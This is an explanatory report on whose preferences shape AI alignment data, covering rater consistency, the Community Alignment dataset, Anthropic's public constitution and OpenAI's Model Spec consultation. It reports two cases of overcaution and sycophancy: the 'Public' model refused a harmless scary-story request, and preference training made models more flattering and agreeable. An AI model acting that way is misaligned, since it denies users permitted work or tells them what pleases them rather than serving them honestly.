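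Some evidence suggests that inconsistent raters lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests to an AI. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this could be an artefact, since somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, filtering for consistency sounds neutral but can change the result as much as a decision about whom to recruit. Age, politics and other recorded traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so comparing the raters' demographics before and after filtering would not reveal the change.

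People's general wishes seem steadier than their individual ratings. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned in 2025. The researchers showed them what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Participants then talked to four models, rated them and ranked them. Their highest-rated model also came first in their ranking in only 68.8% of trials. That is far better than chance, and better than AI simulations of the participants, but in the remaining trials a person's favourite depended on whether they were rating or ranking.

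### Tests on newer models

All 21 models in the original PRISM experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. The follow-up used newer but small models based on Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers trained one version on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants and a personalised version that adapted to each individual. In blind comparisons of one answer from each of four models, participants chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5% and the original Llama model 22.0%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised version only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale.

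This suggests that people's tastes overlap more than the 45% ceiling implies, at least when the training data come from a varied group. Part of that overlap is a preference for longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in a model's first answer was associated with 57% higher odds that participants would choose it. Training on the ratings also made the models more likely to flatter and agree with users. A varied group of raters can therefore share a weakness that better sampling would not correct. The follow-up did not leave any group out of the pooled training, so it does not show what effect exclusion would have had.

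The closest retest of the changes in ranking is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger survey by researchers at Prolific. It had 23,404 people in the UK and the US compare 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The French model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second among the young and tenth among the oldest group. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall and first among older people in both countries.

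So a panel of young Americans would still have chosen a different winner from a panel of their parents' generation. Chance is a less likely explanation here than in PRISM because this study had far more participants, and its statistical model separated the effect of age from those of ethnicity and politics. The model did not control for what people chose to talk about, which might also vary with age.

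Groups of raters also disagree in other recent data. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that people aged 51 to 60 found models' responses less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did, and that ratings also varied with gender, politics and ethnicity. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that different groups of voters on LMArena, a public site for comparing models, often preferred different models when comparing the same two.

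Petrova and colleagues measured how groups rank models, but they did not repeat the welfare experiment on newer models by letting panels choose one and then measuring how satisfied everyone else was. The finding that white panels served the average American better and non-white Americans worse therefore still comes only from the 2023 models. The large survey recruited through the same site as PRISM. This could matter most for age, where the survey found the largest differences, because the over-55s who do paid online studies may be unusually comfortable with computers.

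## The Community Alignment dataset: why representative raters also need varied answers to judge

Raters can only choose between the answers in front of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 study led by researchers at Meta, argues that preference data can therefore be unrepresentative even when the raters are representative. For example, some people who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, raters have to choose on some other basis, such as length, and their choices won't show that religious and non-religious raters want different replies.

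The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, recruited by the polling company YouGov, to compare what people prefer with what models write. Separately, a data-labelling company hired 3,603 raters, whose choices make up the Community Alignment dataset.

### What 15,000 people preferred

YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, and chose between four short answers to each, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers picked the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced between them.

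For 70% of the requests, the opposite values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put reason and individual autonomy first and are more accepting of social change.
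- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, and go with an ethnocentric outlook and low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasise environmental protection, equality for women and LGBTQ+ people, and a say in political and economic decisions.

The researchers scored each choice 1 if the answer was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, the scores clustered around the middle, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other. The distributions looked similar across countries. Most of the disagreement over everyday requests was therefore between people in the same country, and giving each country its own model would not resolve it.

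### What the models wrote

The researchers put the same requests to 21 models from several companies, which have since replaced them all. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional than any of the models, more survival-oriented, or both.

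The analysis left out every occasion on which a participant chose Llama's default answer, so it does not show that the models suited only 41% of people. Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers excluded these choices because the default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four answers. People may also have liked the default because Llama wrote it to answer the request, not to illustrate a value. When the researchers put these choices back in, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in all five countries still came out on the survival side, and the split between traditional and secular-rational values stayed balanced. So the variety in people's preferences looks real, even though the models' usual answers were often popular.

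### When all four answers are alike

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently of one another. If a share q of a model's answers is of the kind a minority prefers, the chance that n independent answers include both kinds is

P(both kinds) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ

With q = 10% and four answers, this is 1 − 0.6561 − 0.0001, or about 34%. For the other 66% of requests, raters who differ on this point cannot show it.

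Suppose that 40% of a representative group of raters prefer the rarer kind of answer and choose it whenever they can. It will make up only about 14% of the chosen answers (40% of 34%). If the developer hired only people who prefer it, the figure would still be 34%. Weighting can't fix this either, because it changes how much each choice counts but not which answers were on offer.

The real figures were worse for traditional values. Averaged across the 21 models, a set of four independent answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. If the rate were the same for every request, about 4% of single answers would be traditional. A developer would then need 23 independent answers for a 60% chance of getting a traditional one, far more than a rater can sensibly compare.

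Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values. Using several models may not add much variety either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Yet when 25 raters compared the same two answers to such a request, they often disagreed about which was better.

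A reward model could in principle still learn from a dataset with little contrast. At q = 10%, about 3,400 of 10,000 requests would have both kinds of answer. Experiments would need to test whether training picks up such a weak signal.

### Asking for answers that differ

As a remedy, the researchers propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this simply by asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". With this instruction, the chance of at least one traditional answer in a set of four rose from 15% to 60%, and of at least one survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

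One request was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and invited the user to talk. When the researchers asked it for answers reflecting diverse values, one suggested trying just five minutes of work, and another defended slowing down and enjoying a conversation.

To find out whether the extra variety improves training, the researchers took the opening messages from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. The first set had four independent Llama answers to each message, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had four negatively correlated Llama answers to each message. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and picked the answer that best expressed a given value. The researchers then trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained model expressed the value more than the original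 model did. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

These are the win rates for the larger of two Llama models after training with DPO:

| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
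| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

The researchers tried four training methods on two sizes of model for each of the four values, 32 tests in all. Negatively correlated answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of them. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by showing it ten examples in its prompt. The improvement extended to self-expression, which the models already favoured, so raters who share a model's usual values also need contrasting answers if their preferences are to show up in training.

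GPT-4o did all the rating in this experiment and applied one value consistently, whereas a real religious rater would also care about accuracy, length and tone. Using the same judge to label the data and score the results is fair for comparing the three sets of answers, but a model that gave excessively religious answers would also score well. The experiment shows that training can pick up a preference once the answers differ in the relevant way, but not that religious people would like the resulting model. The researchers call this positive result "comparatively weaker" than their finding about the usual method because they tested only two dimensions.

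### The people who rated the answers

For Community Alignment, the data-labelling company hired residents of the same five countries in two waves in 2025, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The researchers told them to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. In each turn of a conversation, raters chose between four answers from Llama 3.3 70B. In the first turn, three answers were negatively correlated and one was a default answer. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. The dataset records 233,319 of these choices, two-thirds in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see directly how people differ.

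These raters were much less representative than the people YouGov surveyed. The researchers also had a different target population, as they wanted the raters to resemble each country's users of generative AI rather than all its adults. The company could invite suitable people but often couldn't get them to take part. In the final Indian sample, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. Many people over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call.

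The second wave of hiring focused on groups that the first had missed. The researchers then selected 2,215 of the 3,603 raters to match the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. Most groups in this balanced subset are within 5 percentage points of their target, and the over-55s in France and Italy are within 10.

The US subset was balanced on three attributes but remained skewed on others. Among its raters, 77% had completed higher education and 9% had no more than secondary schooling. About 34% leaned left and 15% leaned right. American conservatives had a wider range of answers to choose from than in earlier datasets, but few of them took part. The researchers warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

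### Who decides how the answers should differ

For the survey, the researchers took four dimensions from the literature, including views on gender roles and on individualism, and tested them on Remesh with about 200 people per country. Participants who disliked all the answers could describe a better one, which gave ordinary people some influence over the dimensions. The two dimensions from Inglehart and Welzel distinguished participants' preferences best. But the pilot samples were small and unrepresentative, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed values that mattered to people.

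The instruction for the dataset asked only for "diverse values", so Llama determined the dimensions on which answers varied. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers. They call these differences a dataset's "measurable preferences", because raters can express a preference only about something that varies. PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while those in the English part of Community Alignment differed more in topic and values.

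When asked for "diverse values", Llama often brought up the environment. It recommended renting or buying second-hand to a user who wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and told a beginner building a website to find a host that runs on renewable energy. Emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the advice being irrelevant, not to hostility towards the environment, and warn that a reward model could learn to penalise such advice even when a user wants it. The same could happen to a minority's values, because even religious raters will reject religious answers if the only ones in a dataset are replies to questions that have nothing to do with religion.

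The analysis also contains the best evidence from real raters that the varied answers brought out hidden disagreement. Raters with different politics reacted differently to answers that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details, and this was the clearest political difference in the data. Uniformly secular answers would have concealed it. However, individual raters disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or a list.

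Answers that vary in the values they express may not vary in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared how far the answers in Community Alignment agreed with the user. In 68% of the English pairs, both answers agreed to the same degree, so researchers can't use those pairs to tell whether raters reward a model for agreeing with them.

Someone also has to decide which differences are unacceptable. The researchers define survival values as going with ethnocentrism and intolerance, so a model that faithfully varies its answers along that dimension could produce bigoted ones. They don't recommend steering models towards every preference. They also kept politics, health and human rights out of the ready-made requests, which were designed to collect many people's judgements of the same answers. Raters could raise those subjects themselves, but the dataset is less useful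 for directly comparing people's judgements on the most divisive subjects.

### Beyond the five countries

Community Alignment has no raters living in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. It also leaves out people in the five countries who know no English, because the instructions were in English. Raters in India had to work in Hindi or English, although about 26% of them were Dravidian, an ethnic category whose languages include Tamil and Telugu.

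Countries differ more when researchers ask about values directly than they did in the YouGov survey, where the requests were mostly about everyday matters. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used people's answers to an international values survey to predict which of five countries each person came from. They were right 89% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The similarity between countries in the YouGov survey therefore may not mean that adding more countries would change little.

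They also object that datasets such as Community Alignment record which generic answers people like, but not the values behind those choices. Their alternative starts from the values survey, which covers 92 countries. Language models used each person's survey answers to write imaginary chatbot requests, each with one response that fitted the person's values and one that contrasted with them. The survey's questions therefore determine how the two responses differ. The first release has about 500,000 such comparisons, based on 100 people in each of 20 countries.

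This reaches people no rating platform could recruit, but none of them saw the responses that the models attributed to them. When Agarwal and colleagues tested models trained on the data, they had to use Prolific, which had too few members in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan found these models' responses more typical of their country's values than the comparison models' responses. This doesn't show that the responses suit the people who live there, because a model that matches the average Indian's values could still give unwelcome answers to the many Indians who don't share them.

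## Public consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried using public input to write or revise the rules their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the most widely supported ones. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank chatbot responses. It used the rankings to look for faults in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

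### Writing a constitution on Polis

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first consultation, which built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with written principles. Anthropic's staff had compiled the 58 principles behind its Claude models, and the researchers wanted to know what the public would write instead.

Participants used Polis, an open-source site where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers report that 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

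### Who could take part

According to its post on the results, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic considered recruiting participants through social media or groups such as Black in AI, but chose a representative sample of US adults. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited people to match the population on age, gender, income and region. PureSpectrum's tools did not let the researchers match on race, so the sample was not guaranteed to include Black or Asian participants in proportion to the population. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as "roughly representative".

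The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, inviting only those who had discussed it with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screen had produced confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much easier test to meet than recently discussing and reading about generative AI, so the screen probably excluded many of the 58% as well as most of the rest.

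Matching on age or income can't correct this if people who rarely think about AI want different rules, for example on how plainly a chatbot should identify itself as a machine. The researchers recommend giving communities with little exposure to AI more explanation of how the systems work.

### Why the two groups add up to 1,094

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. The paper's figure shows 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B, for a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the stated 1,002. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* shows that Polis data give each participant a single group number, so overlap between the groups can't explain the difference.

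Anthropic explains this in the caption to its own version of the figure, which uses the raw data from before the researchers removed invalid participants and comments. The researchers therefore excluded at least 92 people who had voted, about 8% of those in the two groups. Anthropic published the data from before and after the removal, but did not explain in the post what made a participant invalid.

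The reported average of 34 votes per person also suggests that the original group was larger than 1,002. If 1,002 people had cast all 38,252 votes, the average would be 38, but an average of 34 implies about 1,125 voters. However, dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements also gives 34, so the researchers may have reported votes per statement as votes per person.

### From 1,127 statements to 275

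The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that were technically infeasible or concerned a product's capabilities. This removed about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275, before the researchers selected any principles.

Removing a duplicate doesn't exclude anyone's view, but some of the other removals were debatable. The researchers rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Models that work as agents can now send emails, so today the statement would raise a question about how they should behave.

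The researchers also wrote 21 "seed" statements to show participants what a suitable rule looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the result, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear in the public constitution in nearly the same words, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's. Anthropic later gave one of these, on human rights and protection against discrimination, as an example of a public principle that resembled its own, although the researchers had supplied the idea in a seed statement.

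Participants might have proposed similar rules anyway, and they could vote against the seeds and rejected many of them. The researchers had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, including ones about free speech and historical injustice, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a recognisable counterpart in the final list.

### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers scored each one by group-aware consensus (GAC), a measure meant to stop a majority from overruling everyone else. It is the product, over all opinion groups, of the share of each group that agrees:

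GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Here s is the statement, and each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group votes "Agree". A "Pass" therefore lowers the score as much as a "Disagree" does.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the effective cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 ideas, and they feared that training might fail on a document of a very different length. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the cut-off would have been lower.

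Suppose 90% of Group A and 80% of Group B agree with statement X, while 85% of Group A and 86% of Group B agree with statement Y. The last column combines everyone into one group, weighted by the raw group sizes.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | GAC | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 80% | 0.720 | 0.865 |
| Y | 85% | 86% | 0.731 | 0.854 |

X just misses the cut-off under GAC, but would easily pass the same cut-off if everyone were one group. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most statements would score higher with a single group, which would raise the cut-off for 95 ideas. The change in order is more informative. X is more popular overall, but GAC ranks Y higher because Y's support is more even across groups.

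The formula also gives each group a veto. If less than 72.3% of one group agrees, the statement fails even if everyone in the other group agrees. A statement equally popular in both groups needs about 85% agreement in each to pass. Group B has this veto even though it is little more than half the size of Group A.

### A minority without a cluster

Only groups that the method identifies have a veto. Polis reduces each person's votes to a point on a two-dimensional map, then uses k-means, an algorithm that divides the points into clusters around central positions. People who vote like everybody else except on two or three statements will fall into one of the big clusters, however strongly they feel about those statements.

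Suppose 33 of the 1,094 participants (3%) are in Group B and reject a statement that 92% of everyone else accepts. Agreement in Group B falls to 84%, and the score is 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.77, which still passes. If the 33 had formed their own group, its agreement of zero would have made the score zero. Their objection could therefore block the statement or barely affect its score, depending on how the algorithm divides participants into groups.

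Creating more groups would not be a simple remedy, because the score falls as the number of groups rises. If 90% of every group agrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. The researchers would have to lower the cut-off, and very small groups could then block almost anything.

The researchers also didn't check how particular social groups responded to the statements. They chose not to analyse demographic data, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that a few participants spoke for a whole group. These are good reasons for caution, but as a result the paper doesn't show whether older or poorer participants disliked some of the principles.

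Chance probably decided some of the selections too. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have received about 139 votes, roughly 90 from Group A and 49 from Group B. A score of 0.72 would then have a 95% interval from about 0.61 to 0.83. Because the median score was 0.70, many statements were close enough to the cut-off that a different sample could have reversed the outcome.

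### What the public constitution contained

The researchers merged overlapping statements and turned them into instructions for the model, ending up with 75 principles. For example, they condensed ten statements about objectivity and bias into four. Participants did not vote on the merged versions.

Merging duplicate submissions stopped an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it independently, but it also discarded evidence of what many people cared about. Anthropic was not sure it had made the right choice and acknowledged that keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinions.

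About half the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. It had no close match for Anthropic's principle against giving medical advice.

Huang and colleagues saw little sign of polarisation. They measured it as

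polarisation = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

The median was 0.25, equivalent to an 87.5% to 12.5% split if nobody passes. The researchers suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides", but the statements were often too vague to divide people. The final list includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". Two people could endorse both instructions while wanting opposite answers about abortion. The researchers acknowledge that agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about how to apply it.

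The constitution generally left out subjects on which participants disagreed. Two statements lacked enough support across the two groups to become principles: that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. A statement against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion was also left out, because too few participants overall agreed with it.

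The model will still be asked questions that pit liberty against collective welfare, and will answer them according to the rest of its training, so an omission like this doesn't make it neutral. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles that passed.

### How the trained model differed

Anthropic trained a "Public" model on the public constitution and a "Standard" model on its own constitution, keeping everything else the same. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model from 2023.

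| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score reflects how often raters prefer a model in direct comparisons. The 22-point gap on harmlessness corresponds to the Standard model winning about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reported no significant difference. The difference is small whether the measure is harmlessness, as in the paper's text, or "harmfulness", as in its table.

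The clearest change was in social bias. The researchers asked questions that the accompanying text didn't contain enough information to answer, and checked whether the model filled the gap with a stereotype. The Public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, with especially large improvements on disability and physical appearance. The researchers suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability.

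On political questions, the Public model's answers were slightly less similar to those of Americans than the Standard model's were. Its similarity scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives. A representative sample can therefore produce a model with less representative answers if the people in it want a chatbot not to give opinions.

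The models also gave different answers to prompts that the researchers designed to show differences between them. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one, but the Public model refused, which the researchers connect to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary".

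These comparisons test the effect of a different list of principles, not of public participation, because training would have produced the same model if Anthropic's staff had written the same 75 principles. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, although later researchers have used the public constitution to test other models. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it called "likely a mistake" because some public principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. Paid raters from the company Surge AI compared the two models, so the study doesn't show whether participants liked the model trained on their principles.

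### OpenAI's survey of reactions to its Model Spec

OpenAI started from the existing rules in its *Model Spec* (2025). The February version, on which the survey was based, distinguished platform-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. When OpenAI announced that version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it was already running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. It said that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, though they had prompted some changes.

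OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reported the larger exercise. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, around eight times its share of the world's population. The other countries included Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI described a wide spread of ages, backgrounds and experience with AI, but acknowledged that the language requirement and other criteria had biased the selection.

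Participants did not read the Spec. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, rated some ready-made criteria for a good response and could add their own.

To vary the responses, OpenAI had a model generate different opinions about the ideal answer and write a response for each. This avoids the problem Meta's researchers found with four nearly identical answers. But a model again determined which differences participants saw, and participants could not raise subjects that the prompts didn't cover.

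### What 80% agreement means

To compare participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that received the Spec and ranked the same four responses. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, OpenAI found that participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time.

OpenAI did not give a formula in the post. A common way to compare rankings is to count pairs:

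agreement = (pairs that both put in the same order) / (all pairs)

Four responses make six pairs. If OpenAI used this measure, random rankings would agree on three pairs on average, and 80% agreement would mean nearly five. That is a good match for prompts chosen to be contentious, but it is far from unanimous approval of the Spec.

The roughly 80% agreement is also only with one model's interpretation of the Spec. Under the Spec, for instance, a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could lead to different rankings. The ranker had also been trained earlier on human preference data, so it might agree with people partly because it had learned what they like. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be little evidence of whether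 people supported the rules.

For individual sections of the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade each conversation's relevance from 1 to 5 and counted only conversations graded 5. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### From rankings to changes in the rules

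OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested edits to the Spec and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

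Both methods were designed to find preferences that participants shared. An edit that suits most people can raise average agreement even if it makes the Spec worse for a minority. OpenAI left disagreement among participants for future research, and did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement, lists three of the resulting decisions, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three.

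| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fitted OpenAI's earlier intentions, but safe deployment needed more research and product work |

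The change that OpenAI adopted made an existing permission more explicit. The previous wording already allowed "general persuasive political content", provided it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them, and the new wording kept that condition. OpenAI refused the proposal that would have changed the policy itself. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, but OpenAI had said that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules. The summaries describe the support for the other two proposals only as "many" participants or "a large share", so it isn't clear whether either had a majority.

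OpenAI had a serious reason for refusing tailored political content, because rankings of single responses don't capture harms that arise only at scale. A participant who reads one persuasive letter can judge whether it is useful, but can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million versions, each adapted to its recipient.

That also weakens the survey as a way to consult people about such a rule. OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again, just as people using the Habermas Machine were asked to reconsider a draft after reading it. The company did acknowledge that larger changes needed expert advice and more deliberation.

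OpenAI's other policies also limit what a change to the Spec can achieve. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit using its tools to create individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first. OpenAI could respond to a survey by changing the Spec to let the model write such messages, but this rule would still prohibit campaigns from using them.

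### A further study in 2026

OpenAI returned to the same participants for a later study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria that people had rated or written in the 2025 survey, covering 986 prompts. People rated each criterion from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do).

The full CoVal dataset keeps criteria that conflict. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants' criteria included one for giving relevant Islamic context and one against adding religious commentary unless the user wanted it. CoVal-core includes neither. Making the list coherent removed the disagreement, as it did in Anthropic's public constitution. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives.

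The full version is more generous to unusual ideas. It scores a response by adding up the criteria that the response meets, each with the weight

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 has a weight of 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has the same weight, because the average is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so its weight doesn't reflect whether others would support or oppose it. On Polis, participants could find out how other people responded to a new idea.

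To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 previous participants and 297 new ones, to rank new sets of responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the core version 76%.

So discarding the conflicting criteria made almost no difference to how well the crowd's average preferences could be predicted. That is reassuring only if the average is what matters. Dropping a criterion important to 5% of participants might not noticeably change the average ranking, so this test can't show whether the core version serves those participants worse. Comparing the two versions separately for people who had disagreed with the majority would be more informative.

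The study measured preferences and did not itself change the Spec. Hitzig and colleagues stressed that the criteria represented the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that some might conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

### Who kept control

Anthropic gave participants more influence over the content than OpenAI did, but only for an experimental model. OpenAI's consultation concerned a document that guides its products.

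| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | Researchers set the task and wrote 21 seeds; participants could add rules | OpenAI chose the prompts; models wrote the responses |
| Who could block a proposal | Moderators, and either opinion group through its votes | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| What happened to disagreement | The researchers left contested rules out | OpenAI looked for shared preferences and left disagreement for later |
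| Whether participants approved the final wording | No | No |

To exclude a popular rule it disliked, a company using Polis would have had to remove the rule during moderation or visibly depart from the scoring method. Anthropic published the data and code, so outsiders could check. OpenAI also published its participants' data, but its decisions depended on safety policy, product plans and other considerations that were not in the dataset. Outsiders can therefore check what participants preferred more easily than whether OpenAI had good reason to overrule them.

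OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that anyone on its staff can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several sources of proposals. Nobody outside the company has a vote, and its staff don't have to accept a proposal that most consultation participants support.

OpenAI lets users override many defaults for themselves, an option the public constitution did not give dissenters. Someone who dislikes the usual tone or wants a one-sided argument can ask for it. Users can't override the hard rules, which the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls root-level rules, and public input is also least likely to change those.

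A good argument for treating hard rules differently is that many of them protect people other than the user. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb should not be able to get them by outvoting the potential victims or changing a setting. That argument doesn't apply to a rule against scary stories. Anthropic's experiment didn't distinguish rules that protect others from tastes that users could decide for themselves, so the Public model could refuse a harmless request because most participants preferred a chatbot that wasn't frightening.

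## Choosing raters by lottery: sortition-weighted training

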